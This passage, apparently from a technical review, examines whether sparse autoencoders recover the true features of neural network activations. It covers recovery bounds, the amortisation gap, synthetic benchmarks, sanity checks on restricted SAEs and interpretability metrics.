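| Sparse recovery, sufficient | K log(N/K) | 115 | 921 |
| Linear probes, necessary | (K²/log K) log(N/K) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Linear probes, sufficient | K² log N | 1,382 | 138,155 |

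Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the case K = 100 to argue that a typical transformer layer of 4,096 units has room for sparse recovery but not for linear probes. The numbers are only illustrative, since a constant of 5 in the first formula would require more than 4,096 units. The lower bound for real-valued features also applies only if the permitted error is large enough. For K = 100, that error would have to exceed 2.2, although the features are no larger than 1. For K = 10, the bound does apply at useful levels of error. The more reliable finding is that doubling K roughly doubles the number of units needed for sparse recovery but quadruples it for linear probes.

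### What a one-layer encoder can read

A sparse autoencoder applies the same encoder, ReLU(Wy + b), to every input instead of solving a new problem for each one. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Using a fixed encoder in this way is called amortisation, and the accuracy lost by doing so is the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the gap cannot be zero when M < N and two or more features can be active, even if sparse coding could recover every code.

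Their proof uses the encoder's output before the ReLU. With non-negative codes and no offset b, the first output must be 1 when only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. It must still be 1 when feature 2 is also active, so feature 2 must contribute nothing to it. The same holds for every pair, so each output must depend on its own feature alone. The outputs would then vary in N independent directions, but the encoder computes them from only M numbers, so they can vary in at most M directions.

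In the 120° example, with non-negative values and at most two active features, the correct formula for the first feature is

z₁ = ReLU(y₁ + |y₂|/√3).

In terms of the features, the expression inside the ReLU equals z₁ minus the smaller of z₂ and z₃. If feature 1 is active, at least one of the other two is zero, so the expression equals z₁. If feature 1 is inactive, the expression is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs zero. For the code (1, 1, 0), y = (1/2, √3/2) and the formula gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

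A single ReLU unit cannot compute this. It outputs zero on one side of a straight line, whereas the correct answer is zero only inside a 120° wedge between φ₂ and φ₃. An encoder with two layers can compute it exactly, because |y₂| = ReLU(y₂) + ReLU(−y₂). The first layer computes the two ReLU terms, and the second combines them with y₁.

The theorem rules out recovering every K-sparse code exactly. It does not quantify the error, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that it is compatible with earlier proofs that one-layer encoders approximately recover most randomly drawn codes. It also leaves open whether an encoder can detect which features are active, which is an easier task.

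Ivanitskiy and colleagues study that task for binary features, which are either 0 or 1. They use the encoder ReLU(Φᵀy + b), which probes along each feature's own direction. In the 120° example with b = 0, the encoder returns (1/2, 1/2, 0) for the code (1, 1, 0). The values are wrong, but the right features are active, as they are for every binary code with one or two active features.

For larger layers, they prove that if the directions are spread out as evenly as possible, this encoder can identify the active features in every combination of up to about √M of them. With 50 features in 25 units, the guarantee covers up to three active features, though they also show a case with six where the method works. If features switch on independently at random, the encoder succeeds with high probability for many more, up to the order of M/log N.

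Garg and colleagues show why the limit for every combination is so much lower. A ReLU unit is positive exactly when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so it separates "present" from "absent" no better than a linear probe. The roughly quadratic dependence on K therefore remains for binary features. It comes from having to cover the worst combinations, and an encoder that only has to handle typical ones can avoid most of it.

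Features that vary in strength are harder to recover. If the true code in the 120° example is (1, 0.3, 0), the second output before the ReLU is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the encoder misses the weaker feature. The two-layer formula recovers both values exactly.

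## Testing sparse autoencoders and the features they find

Researchers can measure recovery directly when they build the data themselves. They choose the features and the mixing matrix, give a method only the mixed activity, and compare its answer with the truth. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient:

MCC = (1/N) Σ |c_ij|

Here c_ij is the correlation, across inputs, between true feature i and recovered entry j. The sum runs over matched pairs, and each entry can be matched to only one feature. Suppose entry 1 has a correlation of 0.8 with feature A and 0.6 with feature B, while entry 2 has correlations of 0.7 with A and 0.1 with B. Matching A to entry 1, its best match, leaves B with entry 2, for an average of 0.45. The other pairing averages 0.65, and the standard matching procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds it. A low MCC is not enough to tell whether the dictionary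 or the encoder is at fault.

### Early tests of the encoder

O'Neill and colleagues ran such tests in 2024, with 16 features, 8 units and 3 features active at a time. They compared an SAE's one-layer encoder with deeper encoders. They first trained the encoders on the true codes, without using a dictionary, and the best deeper encoder reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 units and 20 active features. They then supplied the true dictionary and trained only the encoders. The deeper encoders again did better, by nearly 10%, and solving for each input's code separately did best.

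Both results fit the amortisation-gap theorem. But in the third test, where every method also had to learn the dictionary, solving for each code separately with the SAE's dictionary gave about the same MCC as the plain SAE. Sparse coding, which learned its own dictionary, scored over 10% higher. Because solving for each code had worked very well with the correct dictionary, these results already suggested that the problem was the dictionary the SAE had learned.

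The team also trained an SAE, a deeper encoder and sparse coding on layer 9 of the smallest GPT-2 model. Nobody knows the model's true features, so they had GPT-4o describe each recovered feature from the text that activated it most. A second copy of GPT-4o used the description to predict which new examples would activate the feature. They scored the predictions with F1, which is high only if GPT-4o finds most of the activating examples and wrongly flags few others. Over 500 features per method, the median was 0.83 for the deeper encoder and about 0.6 for the other two. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, answering "active" every time would score 0.67, so the two lower medians are poor. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they did not train the sparse coding well enough at this scale.

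Zhou and Klindt separated the two tasks more clearly. They tried to recover 16 non-negative features from the activity of 8 units. When they knew the mixing matrix, a sparse solver explained almost all of the features' variance, whether one, two or three features were active. The best linear decoder explained only about half, because 8 units can represent at most 8 of the 16 independent directions.

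When the algorithm had to learn the matrix from the activity, the MCC was about 0.86 with one active feature and fell notably with two or three. One active feature is the easiest case because every activity then points along a single feature's direction. Zhou and Klindt offer the result as an explanation of why SAEs succeed, but their recovery test used a standard dictionary-learning algorithm rather than an SAE.

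### From the encoder to the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues, with Klindt as a co-author, designed a larger test in 2026. They kept 10 features active and raised the total from 50 to 10,000. In training, the first feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list, and in the test only with features from the second half. They trained a classifier on the recovered codes to decide whether the first feature exceeded 0.5. If a code tracked the features that usually appeared with the first one in training, rather than the first feature itself, the classifier would do well in training but fail the test.

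For comparison, they ran an oracle, the FISTA solver with the true dictionary, which showed that the features were recoverable throughout. On familiar combinations, its MCC was at least 0.95 at every size. For new combinations, the paper's conclusion gives a minimum MCC of 0.83, with a classification accuracy of about 97%.

The oracle results also provide an estimate of the constant missing from the compressed-sensing bound. For these random mixing matrices, recovery became reliable at about 2K ln(N/K) units. By that rule, a million features (N) with 100 active (K) would need about 1,840 units.

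The decisive experiment kept each trained SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA. The table gives typical results, though the range for sparse coding holds only for the smaller problems.

| Dictionary | How the code is found | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | The SAE's encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by sparse coding | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
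| True dictionary | FISTA | 0.95 or more |

According to an appendix, the swap produced consistent gains. With 5,000 features and a better-chosen penalty, the MCC rose from about 0.25 to 0.4, but it never came close to the oracle's.

An exact solver cannot repair a trained SAE, because it has to describe the activity in whatever directions it receives. In the earlier example, elephants add (2, 1) to the activity and balls add (1, 3). An SAE that had learned the directions (3, 4) and (1, −2) could still rebuild every activity, but any exact solver would have to describe an elephant as half of each direction, and a ball as half of the first minus half of the second. The encoder is therefore not the main fault, although Klindt and colleagues had mainly blamed it in their 2025 preprint, where they described it as too simple to recover the codes and called closing the amortisation gap crucial.

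The learned directions were far off. With 5,000 features, their average cosine similarity to the true directions was only 0.2 to 0.35. When 10 features were active, a basic SAE switched on about 120 entries per input, and only about one of them was correct.

The swap shows where the error is but not what causes it. An SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together, so a weak encoder may spoil the dictionary during training. In O'Neill and colleagues' third test, the deeper encoders learned dictionaries that were about 10% better. Depth alone does not solve the problem of new combinations, though. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer to the encoder in a problem with three features, the deeper encoder recovered familiar combinations almost perfectly but got the new one completely wrong, because it assigned every input to a combination from the training data.

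Sparse coding also failed on the largest problems, with an MCC of about 0.3 at 10,000 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the main open problem. However, a shortage of data could account for much of the decline, because they used 5,000 training examples at every size. Each feature was active in about 500 examples on average when there were 100 features, but in only five when there were 10,000. When they varied the amount of data for 100 features, sparse coding scored about 0.5 with ten examples per feature and 0.98 with a hundred. A shortage of data does not explain the SAEs' failure, since they stayed at 0.45 or below even with 100,000 examples.

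*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent SAE types on 3,200 features in 100 units, with about 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance in the activity but found almost none of the features. One of these matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, the TopK SAE, recovered 99.9% of the features. Its encoder keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

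When some features were far rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a harsh test because 100 units are only about half the number needed to recover the codes under the rule of 2K ln(N/K). However, TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions can be learned with that few units.

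TopK was also the exception in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests. With 100 features, the directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones. Their paper is inconsistent about whether this advantage lasts with thousands of features. Still, both sets of experiments indicate that "SAEs fail to find the features" is too broad a conclusion, at least for small or evenly distributed problems.

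An SAE can also learn a feature's direction correctly but fail to detect the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 features in 8 units. Every feature had a close match in the dictionary, but 2 of the 22 matched entries never became active when their feature was present. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 never did. One cause is that the toy network stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The matching score ignored sign, so it could match a feature to the entry for its opposite, and the encoder sets that entry to zero whenever the feature is present.

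### Familiar text is an easier test

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They trained classifiers to label texts in eight datasets, using either one layer's raw activity or a code computed from it. Sparse coding had the highest average accuracy at 95.79%, followed by the linear probe on raw activity at 95.62% and a TopK SAE at 94.63%. Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the probe on six. In the smaller model Pythia-70M, sparse coding scored 92.38%, while the SAE and the probe both scored 92.21%.

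The paper states that SAE codes never beat raw activity, but on one dataset of news articles the SAE was slightly ahead, at 94.62% to 94.55%. The more important limitation is that the training and test texts came from the same datasets. A classifier could therefore rely on concepts that usually occur together, which is the shortcut the synthetic test was designed to expose. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. The classifier can also combine many entries of a code, so high accuracy does not require any single entry to match a concept.

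The results show that sparse coding is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 directions. It beat a linear probe by 0.17 percentage points, which is too little to conclude much about superposition.

### Interpretability as a substitute for the truth

For real networks, the third step of Klindt and colleagues' argument replaces the MCC with interpretability. They assume a measure that scores each unit from 0 to 1, and they average the scores over all units. True features score 1 by definition. They also assume that any mixture of two true features scores less, since a unit that responds to elephants is easier to understand than one that responds to elephants and balls. Reordering the units doesn't change the average, which suits a method that recovers features only up to permutation.

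However, a code can get a perfect average score without recovering all the features. If a code has 1,000 units and every one of them copies the elephant feature, each unit scores 1 and so does the code, although it has lost all the other features. Klindt and colleagues write that permutations are the only linear maps that don't lower the score. Apart from changes of scale, this is true of invertible maps, but a map that isn't invertible can copy one feature into every unit. A learned code may not be an invertible function of the true features, so the score needs to be paired with a measure of how much of the original information survives.

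The premise is also doubtful as a claim about people. If a network represents dogs and cats separately, a unit that responds to both mixes two features, but most people would call it a pet detector.

One way to measure interpretability is the word intrusion task. People see several words that strongly activate one entry of a code and one word that does not, and have to pick the intruder. In the list "one, two, three, elephant", the intruder is "elephant". Klindt and colleagues recount that in 2015 Faruqui and others used sparse coding on word vectors and raised accuracy from 57% to 71% and agreement between participants from 70% to 77%. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell's rise from 46% to 92% also came from a test of this kind, but their sparse vectors were only about as good as the dense ones at predicting human behaviour and brain activity.

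These results concern word vectors and predate large language models. The task also has a weakness, which Klindt and colleagues illustrate with the list "apple, orange, android". The intruder is "android" if the topic is fruit, but "orange" if the topic is operating systems. A fixed table of similarities between pairs of words can't give both answers, so a score based on one may penalise a clear feature. People usually infer the topic from the other words, and Klindt and colleagues call for similarity measures that also take this context into account.

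### Whether the features belong to the network

In *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose report a result that would not occur if SAEs recovered a network's features up to permutation and scaling. Klindt and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how SAEs are optimised and how they infer codes, since the answer is unique under the assumptions of sparse coding theory. The synthetic tests support this, but the same instability could arise if those assumptions fail and the network has no unique set of sparse features. Either way, a single SAE's dictionary is not a reliable list of what the network represents. Agreement between runs would be encouraging but inconclusive, because the runs could share a bias, such as the preference for common features that Korznikov and colleagues found.

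Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well SAEs score when they can learn very little. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with a fixed random dictionary, with a fixed random encoder, or with every direction kept at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The table gives their summary figures for the restricted and the fully trained SAEs.

| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
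|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification from a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third restriction still lets a "nearly random" direction move a long way towards a feature. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to some unrelated direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's layer of 2,304 units typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn.

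These results show that the usual scores barely distinguish a dictionary that is free to find the network's features from one that can at best approximate them. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has recovered the network's features, unless the restricted versions score much lower. The results do not rule out that trained SAEs find something real.

Zhou and Klindt tested whether units that are easy to interpret in one network have close counterparts in another, as they should if both networks have recovered the same underlying features. For each unit, they computed an automated interpretability score and the unit's highest absolute correlation with any unit in the other network. The two quantities rose together in all twelve comparisons among four vision models. The relationship was weaker among three language models.

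This test used ordinary neurons rather than SAE features, and shared features are only one possible explanation for the result. A unit with erratic activity would be hard to interpret and would also match nothing, which would produce the same link. For the language models, Zhou and Klindt took the similarities between words from GPT-2, one of the three models they tested, so GPT-2's interpretability scores are partly circular.

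They repeated the analysis on recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area of the brain, in two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images. The correlation between interpretability and matching was 0.158 in one direction (p = 0.0986) and 0.135 in the other (p = 0.312). Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the results do not establish a link, though an analysis of only 110 and 58 neurons could easily have missed a weak one.
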